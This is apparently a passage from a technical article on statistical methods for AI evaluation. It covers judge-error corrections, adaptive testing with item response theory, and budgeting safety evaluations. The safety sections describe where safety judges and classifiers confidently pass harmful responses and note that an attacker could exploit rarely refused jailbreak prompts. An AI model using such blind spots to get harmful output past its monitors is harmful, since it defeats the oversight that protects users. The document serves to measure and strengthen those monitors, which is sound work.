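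Suppose a judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 on clear items. On contested items it is too strict, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Most experts would pass 90% of clear answers and 50% of contested ones. The table shows what the correction gives with different sets of expert labels, ignoring sampling error:

| Source of q₁ and q₀ | Clear | Contested | Whole suite |
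|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 89% | 40% | 64% |
| Pooled labels, half contested | 101% | 39% | 70% |
| Pooled labels, 80% contested | 115% | 44% | 79% |
| Labels from clear items only | 90% | 38% | 64% |
| Separate labels for each category | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A pooled correction gives the right pass rate for the whole suite if the labels have the same mix of categories as the suite, but it is still wrong for each category. When contested items make up 80% of the labels, as some of the earlier allocation rules recommend, the pooled estimate of the suite's pass rate is nine points too high. The evaluator should correct each category separately and then weight the results by each category's share of the suite.

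Unequal weights within a category can cause the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes moderation audits that weight each post by how often people see it. If the judge makes more mistakes on popular posts, error rates from an unweighted sample give the wrong correction.

The judge's error rates can also depend on which system wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Without correction, Gemma appeared 12.7 points worse. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models widened this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval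 of 19 to 49. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before using a shared correction.

Separate corrections need enough labels of both kinds. The catalogue study had only three labels for estimating specificity on films, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect rate was therefore zero or negative, whatever error rates the evaluator assumed.

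### Rogan-Gladen or prediction-powered correction

The prediction-powered correction from the previous section doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this with the Rogan-Gladen correction. For pass/fail grades, the variance of the prediction-powered estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

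where m is the number of expert labels and d is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree. There is no division by J². Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples this variance is always smaller than that of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version, PPI++, gives a weak judge less weight and does better still.

The difference is easiest to see when judge grades are so cheap that their sampling error is negligible. Let r be the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. The formulas then simplify to

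| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | θ(1 − θ)/m |
| Rogan-Gladen | θ(1 − θ)(1/r² − 1)/m |
| PPI++ | θ(1 − θ)(1 − r²)/m |

PPI++ never does worse than the expert labels alone, while Rogan-Gladen does worse whenever r is below 0.71. In the two-category example, r is 0.88 for clear items and 0.61 for contested ones. With 100 expert labels in each category, the standard errors in percentage points are:

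| Method | Clear | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.4 | 4.0 |

For contested items, an evaluator who used Rogan-Gladen would be better off ignoring the judge.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using judges with J between 0.14 and 0.46. They used a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as labels. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost useless. A standard interval from the human labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

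Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from an older evaluation with a different pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it stays unbiased as long as q₁ and q₀ haven't changed, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar problem with its own calibration method. When the pass rate shifted, that method's bias reached 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan-Gladen's stayed below 0.007. If the new items are also harder to judge, q₁ and q₀ change too and the advantage disappears. Labeling a fresh random sample and using PPI++ is therefore safer.

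An evaluator who reports results by category also has to apply prediction-powered correction by category. In the example, the judge's pass rate is 1.3 points too low for clear items and 10 points too low for contested ones. Adding the average correction of 5.65 points to both would give 94% for clear items and 46% for contested ones, instead of the correct 90% and 50%.

### Choosing a remedy

Regrading is worthwhile as long as σ²/n is well above b². Each new grade should come from a different grader. Measuring b requires comparing the judge with experts on the same items. In the example, about 80 labelled contested items are enough to detect the judge's 10-point bias, since the standard error of the average difference is then 5 points.

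The evaluator can also use those labels to decide whether to change the grader, by running other judges on the same items and comparing J in each category. This doesn't require collecting more expert grades. A stronger model won't necessarily fix the mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a cheaper grading model called Jev, and the median verdict of three stronger LLM judges matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. When every judge disagrees with a label in the same way, the label may be wrong and is worth checking.

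Expert grades are the best use of a grading budget if the judge is useful but biased, and they can be reused to detect later changes in the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the items never change, any change in their grades must come from the judge. In all 60 test runs with an unannounced change of judge model, this method detected the change and did not attribute it to the system under evaluation.

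Rewriting the rubric makes sense when graders give different reasons for their verdicts. The evaluator can test a new version on a sample before regrading everything. In the running example, two graders disagree on 32% of contested items. With 100 items graded twice under each version, a fall from 32% to 20% would be about two standard errors, so detecting a smaller improvement would need a larger sample.

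### When disagreement is the result

One objection to treating disagreement as grading noise is that people often disagree for good reasons. Physicians may weigh a treatment's risks differently, and counting the minority's grades as errors discards what those physicians know. Kohli cites earlier research finding that disagreement about sentence pairs was systematic, not just noise. Yet Kohli's measure counts a judge as wrong for siding with the minority, even if people split 52 to 48. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements.

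The objection is strongest against majority verdicts. If every contested answer had a score of 0.6, the pass rate by majority vote would be 100%, even though two in five physicians would fail each answer. Averaging individual grades gives 60%, which correctly describes what physicians think. The formulas for σ² remain valid because they only describe how precisely the evaluator knows that average.

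The average grade doesn't show why graders disagree. If half the physicians pass an answer, they may all be unsure, or all the cardiologists may pass it while all the surgeons fail it. Both cases have a score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so allocation rules treat them alike. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to record who gave each grade and compare disagreement within and between specialties. If the split follows specialty, the useful result is a separate pass rate for each group, and further grades should be used to make those rates precise.

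Reporting disagreement doesn't require many grades per item. Grading 200 contested items twice each would estimate the disagreement rate of 32% with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The grades have to come from humans, because LLM judges that make the same errors can agree with each other on answers that divide people. In Kohli's study, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts went against the human majority.

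## Choosing items to compare or rank models

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several systems is best doesn't need an accurate pass rate for each one. A question that every system passes or every system fails doesn't help tell them apart. Adaptive tests require fewer grades because they give each system questions near the limit of its ability.

### Difficulty, discrimination and information

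Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a statistical theory of exams in which an item is the question alone, since many test-takers answer the same one. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system passes a question is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination measures how sharply the pass probability rises with ability. If ability is one unit above the difficulty, the system passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

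The Fisher information of a question measures how much its grade narrows the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. An adaptive test uses these formulas in a loop:

1. Start with an estimate in the middle of the ability scale.
2. Compute the information of every unused question at the current estimate.
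3. Ask the question with the most information, grade the answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

This rule favours questions that match the system's current ability and have high discrimination (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026). When the discrimination, a, is 1, a perfectly matched question has an information of 0.25, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 44 such questions. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped at this standard error when testing 38 language models on a Chinese medical exam. The models needed about 37 questions each, or 1.3% of the 2,815, and their estimated abilities correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the whole exam.

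Those were multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade without error. Zheng and colleagues chose this format partly because noise from subjective grading of open answers would make the estimates of a and b less stable.

### What flipped grades cost

Suppose a grader flips each pass/fail result with probability ε. The probability of a passing grade is then

$$P' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

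If each grade is flipped with probability ε, a system that always answers incorrectly passes with probability ε, and one that always answers correctly passes with probability 1 − ε. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) gives the maximum slope of a curve with discrimination a, floor c and ceiling d as a(d − c)/4, which here equals a(1 − 2ε)/4. Information is the squared slope divided by the variance of the grade. At the midpoint, the variance is 0.25 with or without flips, so the flips multiply the information there by (1 − 2ε)².

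| Flip rate ε | Information left at P = 50% | Questions needed at P = 50% | Information left at P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 1.04 times as many | 90% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 1.2 times | 61% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.6 times | 39% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 times | 17% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 6.3 times | 6% |

In the running example, graders misjudge 1% of clear answers and 20% of contested ones. A standard error of 0.3 would take 44 questions with perfect grading, but with these error rates it takes about 46 clear questions or 123 contested ones.

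The loss is larger for easy questions because grading errors can outnumber the rare real failures. If a system passes 90% of the time and ε is 0.2, 26% of its grades are fails, and 18 of those 26 percentage points come from correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

Taking the majority vote of three graders would lower ε from 0.2 to 0.10 and raise the information left at the midpoint from 36% to 63%. Using the three grades on three different questions instead would give 3 × 36% = 108%. As with averages, repeat grades make sense only if a new response costs much more than a grade.

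### How contested questions disappear

An evaluator doesn't have to label noisy questions for the adaptive rule. The values of a and b are estimated in a calibration round, in which many systems answer every question. Flipped grades flatten a question's curve, so a contested question with a true discrimination of 1 gets an estimate of about 0.6. The rule weights questions by the square of this estimate, so it avoids the contested question.

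Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 clear and 1,000 contested questions. Every question has a true discrimination of 1, and difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 within each category. For a system of average ability, the rule would use more than 950 of the clear questions before its first contested one, because even a clear question that the system has an 88% chance of passing is more informative than a contested question perfectly matched to its ability.

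Guessing has a similar effect. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) points out that information is highest when guessing is impossible, so without a constraint the test would use only questions whose answers nobody can guess.

This can be an advantage when the noise comes from mistakes in the benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions in an adaptive test of 100 questions, compared with 0.75 in a random sample of the same size. But evaluators can't tell from low discrimination alone whether the answer key is wrong or physicians disagree for good reasons. They want to drop questions with wrong answers in the key, but may care a great deal about questions on which physicians reasonably disagree.

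If a test leaves out the contested questions, its ranking covers only the clear ones. Suppose system A has an ability of 1.0 on clear questions and 0 on contested ones, while system B has 0.8 on both. If both categories have equal weight, B is better, with an average of 0.8 to A's 0.5. An adaptive test that uses only clear questions will rank A first, and a longer test will make the evaluator more confident in that order.

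### What minimum shares cost

The remedy is to give each category a minimum share of the test and use information to choose questions only within each category. Exam designers call this content balancing. Within the contested category, the rule would still tend to select the questions that graders dispute least, so the evaluator should choose some of that category's questions at random.

The effect of including contested questions depends on whether one ability explains performance on both clear and contested questions. If it does, contested questions measure that ability less efficiently. Matching the precision of 100 clear questions then takes 114 questions when 20% are contested and 145 when half are.

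If the abilities can differ, as they do for systems A and B, the evaluator has to measure both. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average of the two abilities as precisely as 100 clear questions estimate the ability on clear ones. An even split needs 183 questions, while the best split, with 62% contested questions, needs 173. That share is close to the 61% that Neyman allocation gave for the suite's pass rate. An unconstrained adaptive test would select no contested questions.

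### How well recent adaptive tests work

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates five benchmarks with stored results from more than 3,000 language models. Its method, ATLAS, estimates how often weak models pass a question by luck. It picks each question at random from the five most informative, and stops once it has asked at least 30 and reached a chosen standard error. Li and colleagues report that ATLAS needs up to 90% fewer questions, and that it used 41 of the 5,600 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

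A random sample of 100 questions also saves a lot compared with the full benchmark, so it is a better baseline. These are the average errors relative to the full benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Method | Questions | Error in ability | Error in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Random | 100 | 0.167 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande | ATLAS | 70 | 0.155 | 4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Random | 100 | 0.103 | 2.1 |
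| TruthfulQA | ATLAS | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | Random | 100 | 0.240 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | ATLAS | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 |

ATLAS needed 30% to 59% fewer questions than random sampling to estimate accuracy with roughly the same error. It did better at estimating ability, which it was designed to do.

Li and colleagues treat grades as fixed, with one stored right-or-wrong result per model for each question, which is reasonable for benchmarks with an answer key. Before the test starts, they drop questions whose results have a correlation below 0.1 with the models' total scores. With noisy grades, this screening would remove many contested questions. For a question that half the models pass, a flip rate of 0.2 multiplies the correlation by 0.6, so a correlation of 0.15 falls to 0.09. Li and colleagues recommend content balancing but don't measure its drawbacks.

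Open-ended answers usually get a score on a scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapt the method to such scores, including those from LLM judges. They model a score as normally distributed around an expected value μ with variance

$$\sigma^2 = k\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

where μ depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty. The noise therefore varies with the expected score, but k is the same for every question in a data set scored with the same metric. A clear question and a contested one with the same expected score get the same variance, so the rule has no reason to avoid the contested one. It instead overestimates how much the contested one reveals.

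For example, suppose the expected score is 0.5 in both categories, and grade noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on clear questions and 0.4 on contested ones. If half of the calibration questions are contested and grade noise is the only source of variation, k is 0.085/0.25 = 0.34. The true standard error of a test with only contested questions would then be 37% larger than the formula's estimate.

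Balkır and colleagues checked how well the variance formula fitted nine combinations of data set and metric. In six of them, including the one with an LLM judge, the formula predicted the variance worse than a constant did. The rankings were no worse where the fit was poorer. But the check grouped questions by expected score, so it couldn't show whether some categories were noisier than others.

Their experiments used stored scores from 21 language models. In each test they held out four models, calibrated on the other 17, and ranked the four for the cost of about 20 questions each. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The average τ was 0.75 for the adaptive method and 0.62 for random sampling at the same cost, which means about 88% and 81% of pairs were in the right order. With an LLM judge on TruthfulQA, the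 values were 0.64 and 0.42.

The method's confident comparisons were correct 99% of the time. However, it labeled 51% of pairs as ties, while the full data left only 26% unresolved. With the LLM judge, it labeled 79% as ties. Calibration took the equivalent of 68 full evaluations, so the method saves money only after about 70 more evaluations.

### Giving compared models the same questions

As in Anand's comparisons, much of the effect of difficulty cancels when models answer the same questions. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, prove this for scores of the form

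$$y = q_m + d_x + \varepsilon$$

where q_m is the quality of model m, d_x is the effect of question x's difficulty and ε is noise with constant variance. For fixed numbers of questions, the variance of the estimated difference between two models is smallest when the overlap is as large as possible. If one model gets 50 questions and another gets 100, the 50 should be among the 100.

Noise limits the benefit. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the difference between two systems' pass rates in the running example with 100 questions per system. The columns differ in how much of the between-item variance τ² comes from difficulty that affects both systems equally.

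| Category | Different questions | Same questions, half of τ² shared | Same questions, all of τ² shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Contested | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Giving models the same questions can reduce the error by more than two-thirds for clear questions, but by only a fifth for contested ones. Most of the remaining error on contested questions is grade noise, which can be averaged out by using more questions.

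Adaptive tests reduce this overlap. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models' tests shared only 11% to 23% of their questions, so the comparison depends on accurate difficulty estimates for the rest. Part of the advantage that Balkır and colleagues found for their adaptive method may come from the baseline, which drew questions separately for each model. A fixed set of highly discriminating questions, given to every model, reached a τ of 0.71, close to the adaptive method's 0.75. The fixed set was less reliable for three models from families missing from the calibration data. It ranked them perfectly or almost perfectly in six of the nine combinations of data set and metric, but got most pairs wrong with both TruthfulQA metrics. Its average τ for these three models was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the adaptive method.

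Zouhar and colleagues keep the questions in a fixed order and adapt only the choice of model. After every model has answered five questions, in their simplest rule, they pick a model with probability proportional to 1/rank, and that model answers its next question on the list. With 15 models, the top-ranked model gets 30% of the new grades and the last-ranked model gets 2%.

A test of the 1/rank rule used about 290,000 human scores from 37 translation campaigns. A version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking averaged 0.951 across budgets with the rule and 0.924 with an even split of grades. Ordinary Kendall's τ was slightly lower with the rule, at 0.885 compared with 0.892, because the weaker models got fewer grades. The rule is therefore useful for finding the best model but not for ranking all of them.

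Another rule gave more grades to models whose scores varied widely and to pairs that were hard to separate. It reached 0.869 on the weighted measure, worse than the even split. Zouhar and colleagues explain that the rule can use up its grades on any model with high variance, whatever its rank. Selecting noisy items to train a predictor has the same problem.

If easy questions come first, models with fewer grades look better than they are. With plain averages, this order lowered the result of the 1/rank rule from 0.951 to 0.849. Estimating the missing scores from the additive model raised it to 0.903, but a random order avoids the problem.

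The additive model includes noise, but the experiments reuse one stored score for each translation, so they treat grades as fixed. The constant-variance assumption also means that no category can be noisier than another. An evaluator who has both clear and contested questions should therefore fix the mix of categories in the list before applying the 1/rank rule.

### Changing the grader after calibration

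A question's discrimination depends on who grades the answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates a separate discrimination for each variant of a judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typo.

Suppose experts with a flip rate of 0.01 calibrate a benchmark, and an LLM judge with a flip rate of 0.2 then grades the adaptive test. The formula assigns each matched question 0.24 units of information, but the judge's grade provides at most 0.09. A test that stops at a nominal standard error of 0.2 uses about 104 questions, but its real standard error is at least 0.33. The evaluator would conclude that systems differ when the grades don't support it.

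Calibrating with the LLM judge and testing with experts excludes questions that the judge grades unreliably, even if experts could grade them reliably. A consistent bias in the judge can also raise a question's estimated discrimination. If the judge rewards long answers on every question, the questions that best separate long-winded systems from brief ones will look the most informative.

One possible correction is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to ratings of hateful comments. Like the model that Dubois and colleagues use, it has a severity term for each grader. But this term only shifts an item's response curve, so it can't account for the flattening that flipped grades cause. Balkır and colleagues re-estimate the question parameters for every metric, and an evaluator who changes judges should do the same.

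If a full recalibration is too expensive, the new grader can regrade a sample of the stored calibration answers from each category. Comparing those grades with trusted labels gives a flip rate for each category. If the flip rate on contested questions has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, each question now provides 36% of the information it would provide with noise-free grading, down from 64%, so the test needs about 1.8 times as many of them.

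### Choosing pairs for human comparison

When an evaluation asks people which of two answers is better, an adaptive platform can show them more pairs from closely ranked models, where each preference gives the most information about the order. Rankings from such data can remain uncertain even on large platforms. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a maths leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

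PP-Rank treats human preferences as noisy and adds an LLM judge's predictions, which it corrects with human answers. Inverse-probability weights, as in active testing, stop the most frequently compared pairs from having too much influence. Without them, the ranking could be wrong no matter how many answers the platform collected, because a single score per model may not explain all the preferences.

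Sargent and colleagues prove that the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect, because it otherwise can't correct the judge's errors on pairs it rarely shows. A better judge reduces how much random choice is needed. In simulations, the method lowered evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

An evaluator who only wants the best few models can also change the type of grade during grading. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, recommend mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at first, to find good candidates, and then more pairwise comparisons to order them. They warn against choosing between ratings and comparisons by how much each reduces the variance of the models' scores, because ratings also measure how good the models are on average, which reduces every model's variance but doesn't change their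 order.

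## Allocating the budget of a safety evaluation

In a safety evaluation, failures are usually rare, and some do far more harm than others. The result often informs a decision, such as whether the failure rate is low enough to release the system. The evaluator may want both an accurate estimate of the failure rate and a list of the worst failures, and these need different ways of allocating the grading budget.

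### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose 0.5% of a system's responses are harmful. An LLM judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so 82% of the responses it flags are harmless.

If the judge's errors are independent from call to call, taking the majority of three grades cuts the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%, because at least two of the three grades must be wrong to produce a false alarm. The rate stays at 2% if the judge repeats the same error each time it grades an item.

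| Grading method | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 45 | 199 | 82% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 49 | 12 | 20% |
| Majority of three, persistent errors | 45 | 199 | 82% |

Errors that persist across repeated calls seem to be common. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared single calls with majority votes and with an adaptive rule that keeps calling the judge until one label clearly leads. On 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, the judge missed 28% to 30% of the unsafe ones under all three methods. The false-alarm rate was 15.9% for both a single call and a majority of five. On Reddit posts, every method missed the same 5 of 50 posts from a suicide forum. Two of those posts denied any suicidal intent, one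 came from a caregiver, and two expressed distress only indirectly. More calls couldn't help because the judge's instructions didn't cover such posts.

The adaptive rule lowered the false-alarm rate on the chatbot responses to 9.5%, but the reported rates correspond to four false alarms instead of seven, and the rule used 80 to 90 calls per response.

Correcting the flag rate for the judge's errors is also sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed error rates when failures are rare. In the example, the judge flags 2.44% of responses, and correcting with the true error rates gives a failure rate of 0.5%. If the evaluator assumed a false-alarm rate of 2.4% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.05%. Having experts check the flagged responses is safer. At 5 dollars a grade, checking all 244 costs 1,220 dollars, compared with 50,000 dollars for grading all 10,000 responses.

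### Counting prompts that clear a threshold

Some evaluators want to know how many prompts a system handles reliably, which means running each prompt several times. Kher and colleagues describe what is known about a prompt's pass probability θ with a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution that Lail used. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and r of n runs pass, then

$$\theta \mid \text{results} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + r,\; \beta + n - r)$$

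With a uniform prior (α = β = 1), ten passes in ten runs give a 69% probability that θ is above 0.9. Thirty passes in thirty runs raise it to 96%.

Kher and colleagues compute three summaries from these distributions: the number of prompts with θ above a threshold, the average θ, and the lowest θ. The summaries can give very different impressions. On GAIA, a set of web-search questions, an agent passed 17 of 27 questions in a single run, but the most probable number with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused most prompts almost every time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, so an attacker could send that prompt.

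To choose the next run, let γ be the current probability that a prompt's θ is above the threshold. If prompts are independent, the variance of the count is

$$\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$$

The selection rule picks the prompt whose next result should lower this sum the most. The greedy version predicts that result from the average of the prompt's Beta distribution, while the Thompson version predicts it from a random draw from that distribution.

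On GAIA and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than running every prompt equally often. But Kher and colleagues measured error against the estimate they would get from all 20 stored runs per prompt. When they instead measured it against a count of the prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, the equal allocation's error after ten runs per prompt was only 11% larger than the greedy rule's on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld. That count is noisy with 20 runs per prompt, so the true saving is uncertain.

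The method also depends on a suitable model of the scores. Another test simulated repeated ratings of 100 responses, from 1 to 5, using the score probabilities of two LLM judges. When the model allowed any probabilities for the five scores, its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98–100% of adaptive runs. A second model assumed that each response's scores cluster around one value, but one judge often split its scores between the two ends of the scale. For that judge, the second model's intervals contained the true count in only 13–23% of runs. Adaptive selection made this worse by choosing the responses that the model described badly.

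### Prompts near the threshold

A prompt close to the threshold can use up a large share of the budget. To make the standard error of a pass rate p as small as its distance d from the threshold takes about

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

runs. With a threshold of 0.75, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.50 needs about four runs and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.74 needs about 1,900. Requiring a distance of two standard errors multiplies both numbers by four.

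A high threshold causes a related problem for prompts that the system never fails. It takes 59 passes in a row to rule out a pass rate below 0.95 with 95% confidence, but only 14 to rule out one below 0.8. On JailbreakBench, the greedy rule saved 54–84% of the runs at thresholds of 0.8 or below but none at 0.95, probably because it had to keep checking the many prompts that the system nearly always refused. At 0.95, the adaptive rules also chose two of the 100 prompts so often that Kher and colleagues had to generate 200 extra responses for each.

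For most decisions, it doesn't matter whether a pass rate is 0.74 or 0.75. The evaluator can therefore cap the runs per prompt and report prompts still unresolved at the cap as undecided. With a cap of 100 runs, the standard error near 0.75 is 0.043, so most prompts with pass rates below 0.65 or above 0.85 will be clearly on one side of 0.75.

Karnam and Joshi put a similar cap on calls to each of three judges. Responses that one judge leaves unresolved go to the next, and those still unresolved after the third go to a clinician. A cap that is too low can waste the whole budget. With a cap of 50 calls per judge, their system sent every response to the clinician and used more tokens than with any other cap they tried. Their rule calls the judge once for each of three possible labels in every round. At an error probability of 5%, it needs 24 rounds, or 72 calls, even if the judge always gives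 the same label. Evaluators should check this minimum before setting a cap.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a prompt produces no failures in n runs, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 600 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, train a model on other prompts to predict how many responses a prompt will produce before the first unsafe one. They then use a separate set of prompts to adjust the predictions into a lower bound that should hold for, say, 90% of new prompts.

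The adjustment requires test runs, and some prompts need many more than others. Davidov and colleagues give each prompt either all the runs it needs or none, with a probability fixed in advance. If a prompt needs f runs, the best probability of running it is proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs 400 runs is therefore half as likely to be run as one that needs 100. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator doesn't change a prompt's number of runs after seeing its responses, so the method can't be combined with the adaptive rules above.

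In an experiment with about 99,000 prompts and a small Llama model, the bounds held for close to 90% of the test prompts at every budget. An automatic toxicity classifier provided the labels, so its errors count as correct labels. The guarantee applies only to the average over all prompts, so the bounds could hold much less often in one harm category.

### Searching for the most harmful failures

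An evaluator who wants to find failures to fix can concentrate on prompts where the model fails often and failure does serious harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested this approach in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, using 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent. Before looking at any results, they gave each scenario an impact score from 1 for looking up information to 5 for irreversible actions. Their rule draws a plausible failure probability for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. For scenarios with few trials, the draw relies partly on features such as whether the task involves a payment.

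The table shows the total impact of the failures found, as a percentage of what an oracle that knew every result could find:

| Selection rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 67% | 70% | 100% |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Risk-aware Thompson sampling | 86% | 90% | 100% |

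Most of the gain at 50 trials comes from multiplying impact by the observed failure rate, which an evaluator can do in a spreadsheet. The advantage over equal allocation shrinks as the budget approaches the 824 recorded trials.

These failures were common. The costs and failures per dollar that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report imply that equal allocation found about 22 failures in 50 trials. If only 0.5% of trials failed, 50 trials would usually contain no failures, so the rule would have to rely almost entirely on the impact scores and might never test an action whose score was wrongly low.

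The measure also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so a high total doesn't mean the rule found many different problems. An evaluator who wants variety can cap the number of runs per scenario.

The share of trials that fail under the risk-aware rule overstates the overall failure rate, because the rule selects scenarios that are predicted to fail. By the same calculation, it found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, or 87%, roughly double the 43% found by equal allocation. Inverse-probability weights could in principle correct this bias, but a few of them would be enormous. Estimating the rate from a separate random sample is simpler. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario with few trials as proven safe, because it is unexamined.

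### Harmful responses that a judge passes with confidence

A common way to save money is to accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a better grader. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) show a limitation of this approach in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They used the grading model Jev as the cheap judge and accepted its verdict when it gave one label a probability of at least 0.93.

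On WildGuardTest, a data set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Escalation by uncertainty can't catch these 30, because they never reach the better grader. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but sent 63% of all responses to the better grader.

Adding a second judge helped only partly. Two open safety classifiers were tested on the same 30 responses, and Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 15 while WildGuard confidently missed 16. If errors had been independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

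Lee and colleagues also had two people label 200 responses from the end of two training runs in which Jev's scores were the reward. Jev had confidently passed some of these responses that another safety model, Qwen3Guard, had flagged. Only 13.3% of those were harmful according to the final human labels, with an interval of 5% to 23%. In the whole audit, people marked ten of Jev's confident passes as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

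These ten cases are weaker evidence than the 30 from WildGuardTest, because the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa of 0.21) and never both marked the same confident pass as harmful. Some of the apparent misses may be responses that people reasonably disagree about.

When failures are rare, the random audit of confident passes recommended earlier has to be large. In this section's first example, the judge passes 9,756 responses, of which five are harmful. An audit of 60 passes, which was enough to catch a 5% error rate, would have a 97% chance of finding none. An audit of 600 would probably find none either, but that result would rule out a miss rate above 0.5%.

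### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

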